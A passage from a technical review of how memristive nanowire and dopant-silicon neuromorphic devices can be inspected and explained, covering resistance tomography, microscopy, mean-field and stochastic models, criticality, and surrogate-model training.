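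Path length also depended on how the team treated the electrodes. All the segments under one electrode are at the same voltage, so they are electrically a single point. Treating them as one shortened the average path. Counting only paths from one electrode to the other removed some of the longest ones, such as those between opposite corners. A graph measure may therefore reflect the position and shape of the electrodes as well as the arrangement of the wires.

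The deletion test shows the direction of the error but not its size, because p is arbitrary. It also assumes that false crossings are spread evenly, but they are probably more common where wires pile up. Tau Anzoátegui and colleagues leave electrical tests on the simulator to future work, so the diagrams have not yet been through the kind of test that exposed the gaps in the diagram of Thompson's evolved circuit.

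Their samples are also easy to photograph because they are sparse. They have about 2,500 wires per square millimetre, enough to cover about 3% of the surface if none overlapped. The networks that other groups have mapped electrically have about 100,000 shorter wires per square millimetre, which would cover about 40% by the same calculation. Optical tracing would be much harder at that density.

### Estimating conductance from the edge

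Electrical resistance tomography estimates a map of conductivity inside a sample from measurements at its boundary. Milano, Cultrera and colleagues (2023), in *Tomography of memory engrams in self-organizing nanowire connectomes*, applied it to networks on 10-millimetre squares of quartz. They pressed 16 needle probes, about 2 millimetres apart, against the network around its edge.

The instrument applies a small voltage between two neighbouring probes and records the current, then measures the voltage between another pair of neighbours. Dividing this voltage by the current gives a transresistance, which depends on how current spreads through the whole network. The second pair never shares a probe with the source pair, which keeps the unknown contact resistance out of the result. This leaves 13 possible pairs for each of the 16 source pairs, so the full set has 16 × 13 = 208 readings, which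 took about 40 seconds.

Calculating the readings from a known map is straightforward. Going the other way is an ill-posed problem, because very different maps can produce almost the same readings and a little noise can change the answer drastically. The software therefore looks for the map σ that minimises

‖R_calc(σ) − R‖² + Ω ‖L(σ)‖².

R is the list of measured transresistances and R_calc(σ) is the list a candidate map would produce, so the first term penalises a poor fit. L(σ) measures how unevenly the conductivity varies from place to place, so the second term penalises rough maps. Ω sets the weight given to smoothness. To choose it, the team took two sets of readings from an undisturbed sample and mapped the difference, which should be blank. They set Ω high enough to suppress the noise without smoothing the map much further.

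The published maps have 100 × 100 pixels, but their real resolution is much coarser. Milano, Cultrera and colleagues put it at about 2 millimetres, the distance between probes. That divides the sample into roughly 25 distinguishable patches, each containing about four million junctions. Any finer detail in the maps comes from the method's preference for smooth maps rather than from the measurements.

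### Traces left by a pulse

Milano, Cultrera and colleagues used the method to look for memory traces, which they call engrams, borrowing neuroscientists' word for the physical record of a memory. They mapped a network, applied a voltage pulse between two probes, then mapped the changes.

In a nearly uniform network, a 10-second, 3-volt pulse left a band of higher conductivity between the two probes. The band then faded until the conductivity map had almost returned to its original state. The change spread over an area instead of following a single shortest path. A simulation of the network as a 21 × 21 grid of nodes joined by memristive junctions produced a similar pattern and decay.

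Another network was uneven, with a more conductive region in one corner. A 10-second pulse of 1 volt raised the conductivity near both probes, but over a larger area near the probe in that corner. The conductive region behaved like an extension of the probe because its voltage was nearly the same throughout. Most of the voltage drop therefore fell at the region's boundary, where junctions switched. This trace also faded. A 2-volt pulse between the same probes changed a larger area, and its trace hardly faded.

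Tomography can detect such long-term memory, which Rager and Webster treat as a warning sign, without any record of how the network was used, but it cannot show what the memory physically consists of. Milano, Cultrera and colleagues suggest that strongly stimulated junctions may form permanent filaments, that wires may break and reconnect, or both. Filaments would only change the strength of existing connections, whereas reconnected wires would make the wiring diagram wrong, and the two would look alike at a scale of 2 millimetres.

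In *Mapping and Tracking Conductivity in Memristive Nanowire Networks With Electrical Resistance Tomography*, Cultrera, Milano and colleagues (2026) applied a pulse of 1.5 volts for 5 seconds, which raised the conductance between two probes by about 31%, and mapped the network's conductivity over the following hour. The maps show a channel between the probes that weakened and broke into a few spots. By the end of the hour, the conductance between the probes had returned to its starting value, but the map still showed a more conductive area near one edge, which the team attributed to a small irreversible change. Measurements between the two probes alone would have suggested that the network had recovered completely.

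On the map, conductivity along the new channel had risen by about 1%, far less than the 31% rise measured between the probes. Smoothing may explain part of the difference, since it would spread a narrow, strong channel over a wide band and make it look weaker.

Cultrera and colleagues also compared the average conductivity from tomography with that from the van der Pauw method, a standard way to measure thin films. The two values differed by 9% to 16% across four samples. This supports the overall level of the maps, but an average cannot confirm where any particular feature is. Better evidence for the features comes from two samples of the same batch that received the same 3-volt pulse. Both showed a straight channel between the stimulated probes, with conductivity up by about 10%.

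### Reading without rewriting

How much a reading disturbs the junctions depends on its voltage. Silver begins to dissolve and migrate at about 100 millivolts. Tomography usually applies a fixed current, which can produce a high voltage across a poorly conducting sample. Cultrera and colleagues instead fix the voltage at 10 millivolts and measure the resulting current.

The team can also check whether the network changed during a measurement. If the resistances in a network stay constant, swapping the source pair with the sensing pair gives the same transresistance. The 208 readings include both versions of every combination, taken at different moments in the 50-second cycle. In one sample the two versions differed by less than 0.6%, about the same as the instrument's noise, so the network did not change while the team mapped it.

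This comes close to meeting the second access condition, reading without disturbing. In earlier tests, Cultrera and colleagues raised the voltage step by step, and below a threshold neither the maps nor the swapped readings changed. But they say they have no direct evidence to rule out stronger local fields that alter a few junctions, and so few changes among a hundred million junctions would not show up in measurements at the edge.

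### Microscopes, tips and heat cameras

Other instruments can resolve much finer detail. In an electron microscope, wires connected to an electrode can appear brighter or darker than isolated ones, because their voltage affects how many electrons they give off. *Emergence of Winner-takes-all Connectivity Paths in Random Nanowire Networks* (2018) used this effect, called passive voltage contrast, to image the parts of a network that had become electrically active. The images show which wires belong to a path but don't give the conductance of each junction.

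Conductive atomic force microscopy drags a fine metal-coated tip across the surface and measures the current at each point directly, but the tip can touch only the uppermost wires. One scan usually covers a square no more than about 0.1 millimetres across, so a sample of 100 square millimetres would need about 10,000 scans. At five minutes each, they would take about five weeks.

A thermal camera detects the heat that current produces. Lock-in thermography switches the current on and off repeatedly and averages the images, which brings out small temperature changes. The method shows the main conducting paths, where the network dissipates most of the power, but misses junctions that carry little current. A current strong enough to heat the wires enough to detect may also change the junctions.

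| Method | What it detects | Area and detail | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy with voltage contrast | Wires connected to an electrode | Single wires, in a small field of view | Scans point by point, so time grows with area |
| Conductive tip | Current under the tip | Detail finer than a wire, about 0.1 mm across per scan | Minutes per scan |
| Thermal imaging | Heat from the main current paths | Up to a whole network, micrometres at best | Whole view at once, averaged over many cycles |
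| Resistance tomography | Conductivity averaged over patches | 10 × 10 mm, about 2 mm detail | 40 to 50 seconds |

Currents also produce magnetic fields, which a cloud of ultracold atoms held above the sample can detect. In *Quantum gas-enabled direct mapping of active current density in percolating networks*, Fekete, Joshi and colleagues (2023) improved this technique enough that they consider it feasible to watch current change its route through a nanowire network. Thermal images alone require assumptions about how heat relates to current. Combining them with magnetic measurements would remove the need for those assumptions, and Fekete and colleagues expect this to allow tests of individual junctions.

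None of these instruments measures the conductance of every junction across a whole device. The ones that resolve single wires are slow or cover a small area, and tomography, which covers the whole device quickly, is too coarse to resolve them. An inspector could use tomography to find a region that has changed, then examine that region with a microscope. The microscope would be of little use for short-term memory, which would fade before anyone could move the sample.

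### A million junctions for each reading

Tomography is far from reading every junction. At about 10⁶ junctions per square millimetre, a sample of 100 square millimetres contains about 10⁸. Swapping the source and sensing pairs gives the same value, so only 104 of the 208 readings are independent, or one for about every 960,000 junctions.

Adding probes helps, because the number of readings grows with the square of the number of probes. With n probes, the scheme gives

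n(n − 3) / 2

independent readings. Setting this equal to 10⁸ gives n ≈ 14,100. Around the edge of the same sample, that many probes would sit about 3 micrometres apart, while the needles in the 2023 experiment made contacts about 40 micrometres wide. The full set of readings, including the swapped ones, would number 2 × 10⁸. At the 2023 rate of 208 readings in 40 seconds, taking them one after another would need about 445 days. Leaving out the swapped readings would cut this to about seven months, but would also remove the check that the network had stayed still.

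Much of that time comes from taking the readings one at a time. An instrument that measured every sensing pair at once for each source pair would need only about 14,100 steps, or roughly 45 minutes at the same time per step. It would require thousands of voltmeters working in parallel, and it would still be too slow for filaments that dissolve within seconds.

The count also rests on generous assumptions: each junction is a single unknown number, the wiring diagram is known, and there is no noise. Even then, one reading per junction may not be enough, because two junctions in series with no probe between them can't be distinguished from one junction by measuring from outside. *Inverse problems related to electrical networks and the geometry of non-negative Grassmannians* (2025) proves that the resistances between boundary points determine every conductance inside if the graph is known and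 the network is "minimal", which roughly means that it has no redundant connections. A random mesh has many redundant connections, and the photographs do not provide a reliable graph. Noise adds to the difficulty, because a single reading in the 2026 experiments varied by about 0.1%, and one junction deep inside the mesh would almost certainly affect the readings at the edge by far less than that.

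The same shortage of readings appears in much smaller devices. *All-in-plane image sensors free from readout integrated circuits* (2026) describes a light sensor with 264 resistive elements and only 20 contacts at its edge. The contacts provide too few independent measurements to determine every element, so the method builds the image from a limited set of smooth bumps. This works when the image is smooth, but in a nanowire network the same assumption would hide a single unusual junction.

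### Faster readings, and whether patches are enough

Mapping has become faster in some respects, but the 2026 tomography is no finer than the 2023 version. Both use 16 probes 2 millimetres apart, and a full cycle takes slightly longer in the 2026 version, about 50 seconds. Cultrera and colleagues say faster versions are possible.

In *Emerging Spatiotemporal Dynamics in Multiterminal Neuromorphic Nanowire Networks Through Conductance Matrices* (2024), Pilati, Michieletti and colleagues had already shown how much parallel electronics can speed up measurement. They pressed a 4 × 4 grid of pins onto the network, each with its own measuring channel, and measured the conductance between 112 pairs of pins in about 3 seconds. They raised the voltage between two pins until the network switched on, then stopped applying it. The conductance between those two pins fell back to its "off" level in about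 70 seconds, but the full set of pairs took more than 260 seconds to resemble its original state. The readings used 100 millivolts, which is ten times the level in the tomography experiments and close to the switching threshold, so they may have disturbed the network slightly.

While a voltage was driving the network, the same instrument could record the voltage at all the pins ten times a second, which is fast enough to follow activity as it spreads. The voltage at some pins jumped about 25 seconds before the whole network switched on, and at others it jumped at the moment the network switched. But this method measures voltages at 16 points, not conductances, and it works poorly while the network relaxes, because the low voltage needed to avoid disturbing the junctions gives a weak signal.

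An inspector may not need to know every junction. Milano, Cultrera and colleagues argue that a dense, even network behaves like a continuous sheet, and they compare their maps with brain scans, which show regions rather than single synapses. They propose that a conductivity map could eventually predict how the network responds between two contacts placed anywhere on it. This is plausible when the network is not changing and the signals are weak, because the response then depends only on the conductances, and small irregularities largely average out.

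Predicting how the network will change is harder. Whether a junction switches depends on the voltage across it, and its switching alters the voltages elsewhere, so networks with the same patch-level map may develop differently. Milano, Pilati and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Memristance and transmemristance in multiterminal memristive systems* that readings at the terminals reflect the internal state but do not describe it completely. Kasdorf, Simpson-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework* that nobody can precisely extract the state of single junctions, because they all interact. Their simulator gives the voltage at every node, but only for networks it generates. In a physical network, an inspector can currently tell which region has changed and roughly how long the change has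 lasted, but not which junctions changed.

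## Silver nanowire networks: explaining what the network computes

Researchers can try to explain how a nanowire network does a particular task without knowing the state of each junction. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they can show exactly how the readout layer turns electrode signals into an answer. They can also describe how the conductance between two electrodes rises and falls, as long as the network is not close to an abrupt change. They can't yet explain why a given electrode carries a signal that helps distinguish one digit from another.

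### From pixels to a digit

Zhu, Lilak and colleagues at the University of Sydney and UCLA ran the digit experiment, reported in *Online dynamical learning and sequence memory with neuromorphic nanowire networks* (2023). They let silver selenide wires settle on a 4 × 4 grid of electrodes. They used 28 × 28 (784-pixel) images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

1. A computer converts the brightness of each pixel into a voltage between 0.1 and 1 volt. It applies these voltages to one electrode in turn, for a millisecond each, so an image takes 0.784 seconds.
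2. The experimenters ground a second electrode and record the voltage at five others.
3. The recorded signals are out of step with the input by 10 to 100 milliseconds, so software shifts each one back into line.
4. The readout layer multiplies the 5 × 784 = 3,920 recorded voltages by a table of weights with ten rows, one for each digit. The row with the highest score gives the answer.
5. During training, the software compares the scores with the correct label and adjusts the weights after every image.

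After training on 50,000 images with a new algorithm, the readout classified 93.4% of 10,000 test images correctly using five recording electrodes and 91.6% using one. A conventional method, which went through the training images 100 times in batches of 100, reached 91.4% with five electrodes and 86.6% with one. Both methods used the same recordings, so the gain came from the new algorithm, which UCLA calls the key innovation, and not from the mesh. When Zhu and colleagues turned off an error-correction step in the algorithm, its accuracy became comparable to that of the conventional method.

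The main text doesn't report how well the same readout would do on the raw pixels, so we can't tell from the 93.4% how much the mesh contributed. It evidently contributed something, because extra electrodes would hardly have helped if each had carried only a scaled copy of the input. Most of the improvement came with the second electrode. Caravelli and colleagues likewise report that, in simulations, a readout with a few electrodes performs nearly as well as one that uses every node. A network can therefore be useful with far fewer electrodes than an inspector would need to explain it.

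The readout itself is easy to explain. Its score for the digit 5 is

score(5) = Σ w(5, m, i) × v(m, i),

where v(m, i) is the voltage at electrode m during pixel i, w is the matching weight, and the sum runs over all electrodes and pixels. There are 39,200 weights in all. Anyone with the weights and the recording can list exactly how much each electrode added to the score at each moment. Suppose the readout mistakes a 5 for an 8. An engineer might find that the voltage at electrode 12 was unusually low about 400 milliseconds into the image.

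The engineer can trace the output back only as far as that voltage. The voltage depends on the current pixel, on earlier pixels that changed the junctions, and on the conductance of junctions throughout the mesh, which nobody has measured. In a software network, the engineer could continue back through the layers.

Zhu and colleagues explained slightly more using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They calculated it between the correct digit and the voltage at each electrode and pixel position. The values were highest for the digit 1, which the readout classified correctly 98.4% of the time, and lowest for 5 and 8, which it classified correctly about 89.5% of the time. Some electrodes also seemed to carry more information about particular digits.

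Compared position by position, the electrode voltages carried much more information about the digit than the input voltage did. The mesh can't add any such information, but a voltage that also reflects earlier pixels can reveal more than the current pixel alone. Like a probe in a language model, this measurement detects information without showing how it got there.

### Redrawing an earlier digit

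Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the network retains a trace of earlier digits. They repeatedly fed in the sequence 1 4 7 5 1 4 7 9, using different handwritten examples each time, then trained a linear readout to reconstruct one image from the signals recorded during the digits that followed it. These signals included the network's conductance, which can hold a trace of past inputs because it responds with a delay.

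A readout could do fairly well at this without any memory in the mesh. The order of the digits never changes, so the readout could infer the earlier digit from the later ones and draw a typical example of it. The sequence 1 4 7 follows both 5 and 9, and the redrawn 9s improved abruptly once the readout could use a fourth digit, which distinguishes the two cases.

To check for real memory, the team replaced parts of the conductance signal with the voltage from an electrode that responds almost instantly. The redrawn images got worse as the team replaced more of the signal, especially when the replaced parts came from the middle of a digit. This is a form of ablation, although it removes a measured signal rather than part of the mesh. If the substitute was equally informative in other respects, the result is good evidence that the conductance signal contains a useful memory trace, but it doesn't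 identify the junctions that hold the trace.

### Following information through a simulated network

Two measures from information theory describe what individual parts of a network do with information. Active information storage is the mutual information between a component's past and its next value. *Neuroevolution on the Edge of Chaos* (2017), which describes both measures for recurrent software networks, gives it as

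storage = Σ p(past, next) log₂ [ p(past, next) / (p(past) p(next)) ],

where the sum covers all possible pasts and next values, and the past extends back as far as possible. If the past is no guide to the next value, the fraction equals 1 and the storage is zero. A wire whose voltage repeats a regular cycle has high storage.

Transfer entropy from Y to X is the information that Y provides about X's next value beyond what X's own past already provides:

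transfer entropy = I(Y now; X next | X past).

Here I is mutual information and the bar means "given". The measure is directional, so the value from Y to X can differ from the value from X to Y.

Zhu, Hochstetter and colleagues (2021), in *Information dynamics in neuromorphic nanowire networks*, calculated both measures in simulated networks of 100 wires and 261 junctions. The first conducting path between the electrodes formed after 1.22 seconds. Transfer entropy was low at first, rose sharply around that moment and then fell. Storage also rose, but stayed high.

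When the first path formed, the most central junctions had already switched on. Transfer entropy was highest at less central junctions that were just beginning to switch. A thermal camera, which shows where most of the current flows, would therefore have missed much of this activity. The areas where transfer entropy was highest at 1.1 seconds went on to become part of the first path, so the measure might give some warning that a network is about to switch.

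These results come entirely from simulation. In the digit paper, Zhu and colleagues say that a physical device has too few electrodes for calculating the measures element by element. On such a device, they could measure only the mutual information at the electrodes.

Transfer entropy also measures prediction, not causation. It generalises Granger causality, which produced a false link between two parts of the 6502 processor. In a mesh, one input drives all the junctions, so one junction's activity may help predict another's even if neither affects the other. Altering a single junction would test for causation, but this is practical only in simulation.

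### One equation for a whole network

A different kind of explanation ignores individual signals and looks for a simple law that the whole network follows. Caravelli, Milano and colleagues (2023), in *Mean field theory of self-organizing memristive connectomes*, began with a single silver junction. Its state g runs from 0, when it conducts least, to 1, when it conducts most:

G = G_min (1 + χg)

dg/dt = κ_P exp(η_P Δv) (1 − g) − κ_D exp(−η_D Δv) g

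G is the conductance, Δv is the voltage across the junction, χ measures how far the conductance can rise above its minimum, and the κ and η terms are constants. In the second equation, the first term describes growth, which is faster at higher voltage and slows as g approaches 1, and the second term describes decay.

Because the junctions in a mesh affect one another's voltages, a network of N junctions needs N equations for the states and another 2N for the currents and voltages. The team solved the part that comes from Kirchhoff's laws exactly. Apart from an overall factor, the list of junction voltages is

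Δv = (I + χΩg)⁻¹ ω.

Here, I is the identity matrix, g is now a matrix with the junction states along its diagonal, Ω is a matrix that depends on the wiring, and ω describes how strongly each junction responds to a voltage applied at the electrodes. The inverse makes the network hard to explain. Its series expansion contains products of two junction states, then three, and so on, so each junction's effect depends on the states of the others. If χ were zero, the inverse would drop out of the equation and the mesh would be an ordinary network of fixed resistors.

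The mean-field approximation replaces the separate states in the inverse with one weighted average, ⟨g⟩, and the separate responses in ω with their average. This leaves a single equation with the same form as the one for a single junction, but with different constants and with the applied voltage V divided by 1 + χ⟨g⟩. The details of the wiring affect this equation only through constants that the experimenters fit to measurements.

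To test the equation, the team applied 2 volts between two probes on a silver network for 100 seconds, then used a small voltage to track how the conductance decayed. The equation reproduced the rise and fall in conductance when its constants were fitted to the data. A whole network can therefore behave like a single junction when measured between two points.

The constants depend on where the probes are, so a new pair of positions would generally need a new fit. The average conductance ⟨g⟩ also doesn't show how conductance is distributed. Two networks with the same ⟨g⟩ could produce different voltages at the five electrodes of the digit experiment, and the readout uses those differences.

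### One valley or two

Caravelli and colleagues describe the mean-field equation in their review as motion in an effective potential U:

d⟨g⟩/dt = −dU/d⟨g⟩.

The average state behaves like a ball rolling through thick syrup to the bottom of a valley, and the applied voltage sets the shape of the landscape. If there is one valley, the ball ends up there wherever it starts. If there are two, one at low conductance and one at high, where it ends up depends on where it starts, and a small push near the ridge between them can determine which one it reaches.

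The equation fitted to the silver network gives a landscape with only one valley at any fixed voltage. As ⟨g⟩ rises, the growth term shrinks and the decay term increases, so they can balance at only one value of ⟨g⟩. The experiment therefore tested the theory in its easier case, because landscapes with two valleys come from other versions of the theory.

Simulations provide evidence that nanowire networks can have two stable states. In *Avalanches and edge-of-chaos learning in neuromorphic nanowire networks*, Hochstetter, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found that an inactive network switched on only above a threshold voltage. Once on, it stayed on until the voltage fell to about half that threshold, so between these two voltages its state depended on its history. Their experiments on real networks also showed an abrupt transition, but it was difficult to return a network to exactly the same starting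 state.

If a network always settles to the same state at a given voltage, verification tests from one starting point are informative about others, but if it has two stable states at that voltage, a test might miss one of them.

### Adding noise and jumps

*Self-organizing neuromorphic nanowire networks as stochastic dynamical systems* keeps a single variable for the whole network but allows for random changes:

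change in g = θ(g̃ − g) dt + σ dW + Γ dq.

The first term pulls g towards its resting value g̃ at a rate θ. The second adds continuous noise of strength σ, and the third adds occasional jumps of size Γ. The resting value and the rate both depend on the voltage.

The experimenters tested the model on a real network at 66 voltages from 0.1 to 6.6 volts. The resting conductance followed an S-shaped curve as the voltage rose. The model reproduced this curve and the main features of how the network approached each resting value. Unlike the networks in Hochstetter and colleagues' simulations, this one seemed to reach the same resting value at a given voltage regardless of its starting state. The experimenters say that proving this would take a wider range of starting states.

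They then held the network at 3.6 volts and recorded its fluctuations for more than 15,000 seconds. The small fluctuations followed a bell curve. Jumps occurred about once every 12 seconds and seemed independent of each other. The probability of a jump of size Γ fell roughly as Γ^−2.78.

An inspector could use such a model to judge whether a reading is normal. Without jumps, the variance of g would be σ²/(2θ), and a reading much further from the resting value than this variance predicts would suggest that the device had changed. Jumps make this harder because, with an exponent smaller than 3, rare large jumps contribute most of the variance from jumps, so an alarm calibrated to the ordinary noise would also go off in a healthy network.

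The experimenters suggest that a jump happens when one or a few junctions in important positions connect or disconnect a whole area of the network. The model gives the odds of a jump in the next minute, but it can't identify those junctions, so it can't explain any particular jump.

### Where small differences grow

Mean-field theory fails near a transition. In simulations described in Caravelli and colleagues' review, the junction states spread apart after a voltage step close to the transition, and their average departed from the predicted curve. Noise can also push the network from one valley to the other. Away from the transition, the junctions relaxed smoothly and the prediction was accurate.

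The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how quickly small differences grow. If two copies of a network start a tiny distance d apart, the distance after time t is roughly

d × exp(λt).

Hochstetter and colleagues drove a simulated network of 100 wires with a triangular wave alternating between positive and negative voltage. At 0.1 cycles per second, λ, the rate at which small differences grow, was −2.6 per second, so differences died away. At 0.85 cycles per second, λ was +4.1 per second and the behaviour was chaotic. With λ that high, an error of one part in a million would become as large as the signal in about 3.4 seconds, but a tomography scan takes at least 40 seconds. Even a perfect map of the junctions would be too out of date to predict the network's behaviour before the scan had finished.

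Many researchers expect networks to compute best near such transitions. *Ergodicity, lack thereof, and the performance of reservoir computing with memristive networks* (2023) cites earlier work showing that nanowire networks store and process information best at conductance transitions. *Cycle equivalence classes, orthogonal Weingarten calculus, and the mean field theory* (2023) says more cautiously that memristive systems "seem to perform better near critical transitions". If so, the most useful settings are also among the hardest to explain.

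The clearest support comes from Hochstetter and colleagues' simulations. They trained a readout to turn a triangular wave into other waves, with an accuracy of 1 for a perfect match. When the target was a wave of double the frequency, accuracy was zero in the more ordered regime but reached 0.79 near λ = 0, the "edge of chaos". Accuracy for a square wave peaked at 0.86 in or near the same region. Strongly chaotic networks did worse than those at the edge on every task. In Zhu and colleagues' 2021 simulations, networks also performed learning and memory tasks best when they started at the transition between inactive and active.

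Real networks also show signs of criticality, the special behaviour of a system at a transition. One junction's switching shifts voltage onto others, which can set off an avalanche of further switching. In real networks close to the threshold voltage, Hochstetter and colleagues found that the probabilities of an avalanche's size S and duration T followed power laws, S^−τ and T^−α. Power laws alone are weak evidence, because simple random processes can produce them. A stricter test is whether the average size grows with duration as T^γ, where

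γ = (α − 1) / (τ − 1).

The measured values of τ ≈ 2.05 and α ≈ 2.25 give γ ≈ 1.2, and a direct measurement gave the same value.

But this doesn't show that real networks compute best at the edge of chaos, because avalanches and chaos involve different transitions. In Hochstetter and colleagues' simulations, avalanches near the edge of chaos did not follow power laws. They also compared tasks only in simulation, and performance on the easiest task, producing a sine wave, was no better at the edge of chaos. The independent jumps measured at 3.6 volts are also evidence against criticality, though only at that voltage, since a critical network should produce jumps that are correlated in time. However, the review by Caravelli and colleagues cites recent experiments in which targeted stimulation created critical states in chosen regions and influenced how the network computed.

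So the case is reasonable for difficult transformations of signals, but not for every task. The digit experiment used only positive voltages, and in the simulations repeated pulses of a single sign never caused chaos, so the experiment's accuracy probably did not depend on chaos. An operator who needed a predictable device could choose voltages and frequencies at which differences shrink, and accept poorer performance on harder tasks.

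### Networks of metal particles

Networks of metal nanoparticles behave similarly, but they switch much faster and for a different reason. In a typical version, tin particles deposited on a surface in a vacuum form groups separated by tiny gaps. Electrons tunnel across the gaps, and the current falls exponentially as a gap widens. A weak electric field pulls surface atoms into a small bump, or "hillock", that narrows the gap. A stronger or longer-lasting field extends the hillock into a filament that closes the gap. There is no evidence so far that tin networks in a vacuum rely on ions moving through a coating, as silver nanowires do.

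This changes how researchers control the network. Nanoparticles conduct where they touch, so they must cover just enough of the surface to almost form a continuous path. Nanowires have an insulating coat and can be packed much more densely, but Hochstetter and colleagues had to tune the voltage to see critical avalanches. Nanoparticle networks at the right density don't need this tuning, because heating and electromigration (the movement of atoms by a current) break filaments and return the network to a critical state.

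Nanoparticle networks would be harder to inspect. Their changes typically take microseconds, so a 40-second scan would average over millions of them. The critical state may also be harder to avoid when the network returns to it by itself. Low voltage should help, because weak fields produce hillocks rather than filaments. Caravelli and colleagues say that the plasticity of these networks needs further study. Researchers have recently added molecular memristors to give the networks long-term memory.

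### When the mesh itself learns

In associative learning, the nanowire mesh stores what the system learns, whereas in the digit experiment the readout weights did. The experimenter applies a pattern, measures the output and compares it with a target. The experimenter then applies corrective voltages that strengthen some conducting pathways and weaken others, and repeats the process until the pattern produces the target output.

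Caravelli and colleagues describe an application to the n-back task, a test of working memory in which a subject compares the current item with one from several steps earlier. Positive and negative feedback turned short-term memory in the network into long-term memory. The number of patterns such a network can store is still unknown.

Learning is much easier to audit when it happens in the readout rather than the mesh, because readout weights are stored in a file. Even if the readout keeps learning in use, the owner can save a version after every update, compare it with earlier versions and restore an old one if something goes wrong. The mesh may still drift and make the weights less accurate, but the auditor can see which weights the system used.

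A network trained by association has no such file, and tomography would show only that some patches conduct better than before. The mean-field average is even less informative, because two networks that learned different associations could have the same average conductance. The auditor also cannot copy the learned state to a second device for testing.

A complete log of the training signals would help an auditor see what the trainer intended, but it would not be enough to reconstruct the trained network, because the effect of each correction depends partly on chance and partly on the signals the network has already received. The auditor would have to test the trained network by applying patterns and measuring the outputs, and patterns strong enough to test what it has learned may also change it.

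## Dopant networks in silicon: studying a software model in place of the device

An auditor who cannot interpret a trained nanowire mesh might fit a software model to it and study the model instead. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands have worked this way for years with a much smaller device, a patch of doped silicon with eight electrodes. Their models predict the device's output accurately when the voltages and conditions are similar to those used for fitting, but researchers can learn very little from them about what happens inside the silicon. In 2026 the group revised its explanation of what happens there without having to change its fitted models.

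### Choosing a function with voltages

The researchers implant boron atoms in silicon and place eight metal electrodes in a ring about 300 nanometres across. The boron atoms, or dopants, land at random. In the group's original account, charge crosses the device by hopping from dopant to dopant, and because charges repel each other, each hop depends on where the other charges are. Seven electrodes receive voltages and the eighth delivers a current. Some of the seven voltages carry the data, and the rest, called control voltages, select the function the device computes.

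One such function is XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Raising the second input has to raise the current when the first input is 0 and lower it when the first input is 1. A dopant network can do this if its five control voltages are set correctly, but a network of fixed resistors cannot, because each input changes the current by an amount that doesn't depend on the other inputs.

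In *Classification with a disordered dopant-atom network in silicon*, Chen, van Gelder and colleagues (2020) used this nonlinearity to separate classes of data that no straight line can separate. They found the control voltages by artificial evolution, the method Thompson used to produce his tone discriminator. *Material learning with dopant network processing units* describes using the device as part of a network that recognises handwritten digits by scanning each image patch by patch.

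For logic gates, the evolutionary score was

F = m / (√MSE + k|c|),

where m is the gap between the currents for 0 and 1, MSE is the mean squared deviation from a perfect gate, c is the background current and k is 0.01. Tertilt, Mensing and colleagues (2023), in *Critical nonlinear aspects of hopping transport for reconfigurable logic*, used the same score in simulations to see how common good gates are. On one simulated device, about 0.15% of random control voltages gave an AND gate with a score above 10, but only 0.007% gave an XOR gate that good. XOR gates had more separate regions of suitable voltages than AND gates, an estimated 17 against 5, but each region was nearly 70 times smaller.

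### A network fitted to the device

Evolution on the hardware was slow. In *A deep learning approach to realize functionality in nanoelectronic devices*, Ruiz Euler, Boon and colleagues (2020) replaced it with a search in software. Physics World's *Electrically tuneable network learns fast* reports that this was about 100 times faster. They applied many combinations of voltages to the device and trained a deep network, called a surrogate model, to predict the resulting current. They then kept the network's weights fixed, treated some of its inputs as adjustable control voltages, and used gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error) to find settings for a task. When they applied those settings to the real device, it behaved as the model had predicted. The tasks included logic gates, sorting points into two classes, and converting 2 × 2 patches of pixels into currents.

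A follow-up paper from the same year, *Dopant Network Processing Units*, describes a model of this kind with five hidden layers of 90 units each, trained on 4.5 million combinations of voltages and their measured currents. On 450,000 new combinations, its typical error was 1.4 nanoamps, or 0.35% of the device's output range.

The follow-up also tested settings from the model on hardware. The task was to separate two concentric classes of points with a gap of only 6.25 millivolts between them. A single device classified 77% of the test points correctly. A network of five reached 94%, although the experimenters had only one physical device and used it for each of the five in turn.

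The same paper shows that a model can fit a device closely and still overestimate what the device can do. The experimenters looked for control voltages that would produce every possible labelling of a set of points as 0 or 1. In the model they found voltages for all 64 labellings of six points, but on the device they could produce every labelling only for sets of up to five points, because noise blurred some of the outputs.

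### Devices that work at room temperature

Most early devices ran at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. *In-Materia Speech Recognition (2024)* describes devices that work at room temperature because their makers skipped an acid-cleaning step. These devices also have a memory lasting some milliseconds, which helps them process speech. The surrogate models described above predict a settled current from the present voltages alone, so they have no such memory.

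Escudero, Zolfagharinejad and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Analogue Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks based on Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units*, fitted a separate surrogate to each of six devices and used the surrogates to build Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, in which each connection applies a learned curve to its signal instead of multiplying it by a weight. On hardware, with one device again used for every part of the network, their networks separated two crescent-shaped classes perfectly and two entwined spirals with 91.3% accuracy.

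In *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (October 2026), van den Belt, Escudero and colleagues used training to choose which electrode receives which signal. This raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 94.5% to 96.9%, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, from 62.8% to 68.0%. Both results come from models calibrated on real devices, and no physical network classified the images. As the networks grow, more of the published evidence comes from testing models of the devices rather than the devices themselves.

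### Keeping the device in the loop

Settings that work in a software model may fail on the device. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem with physics-aware training in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*. The physical system produces the outputs, and a software model supplies only the gradients, which measure how the error changes with each setting.

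1. The experimenter feeds a training example into the physical system, together with the current settings.
2. Instruments measure the output.
3. A computer compares the measured output with the intended one and calculates the error.
4. The computer uses the software model to estimate the gradient.
5. It moves each setting a small step in the direction that should reduce the error, and the cycle starts again.

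If θ stands for the settings, η for the step size and ĝ for the model's estimate of the gradient, the last step is

θ_new = θ − η ĝ.

If the true gradient is g and the estimate is ĝ, a small step −ηĝ changes the error by about −η (g · ĝ). The error falls whenever the angle between g and ĝ is less than 90 degrees, so a rough estimate is enough to make progress. The computer also always has the true error, because it comes from a measurement.

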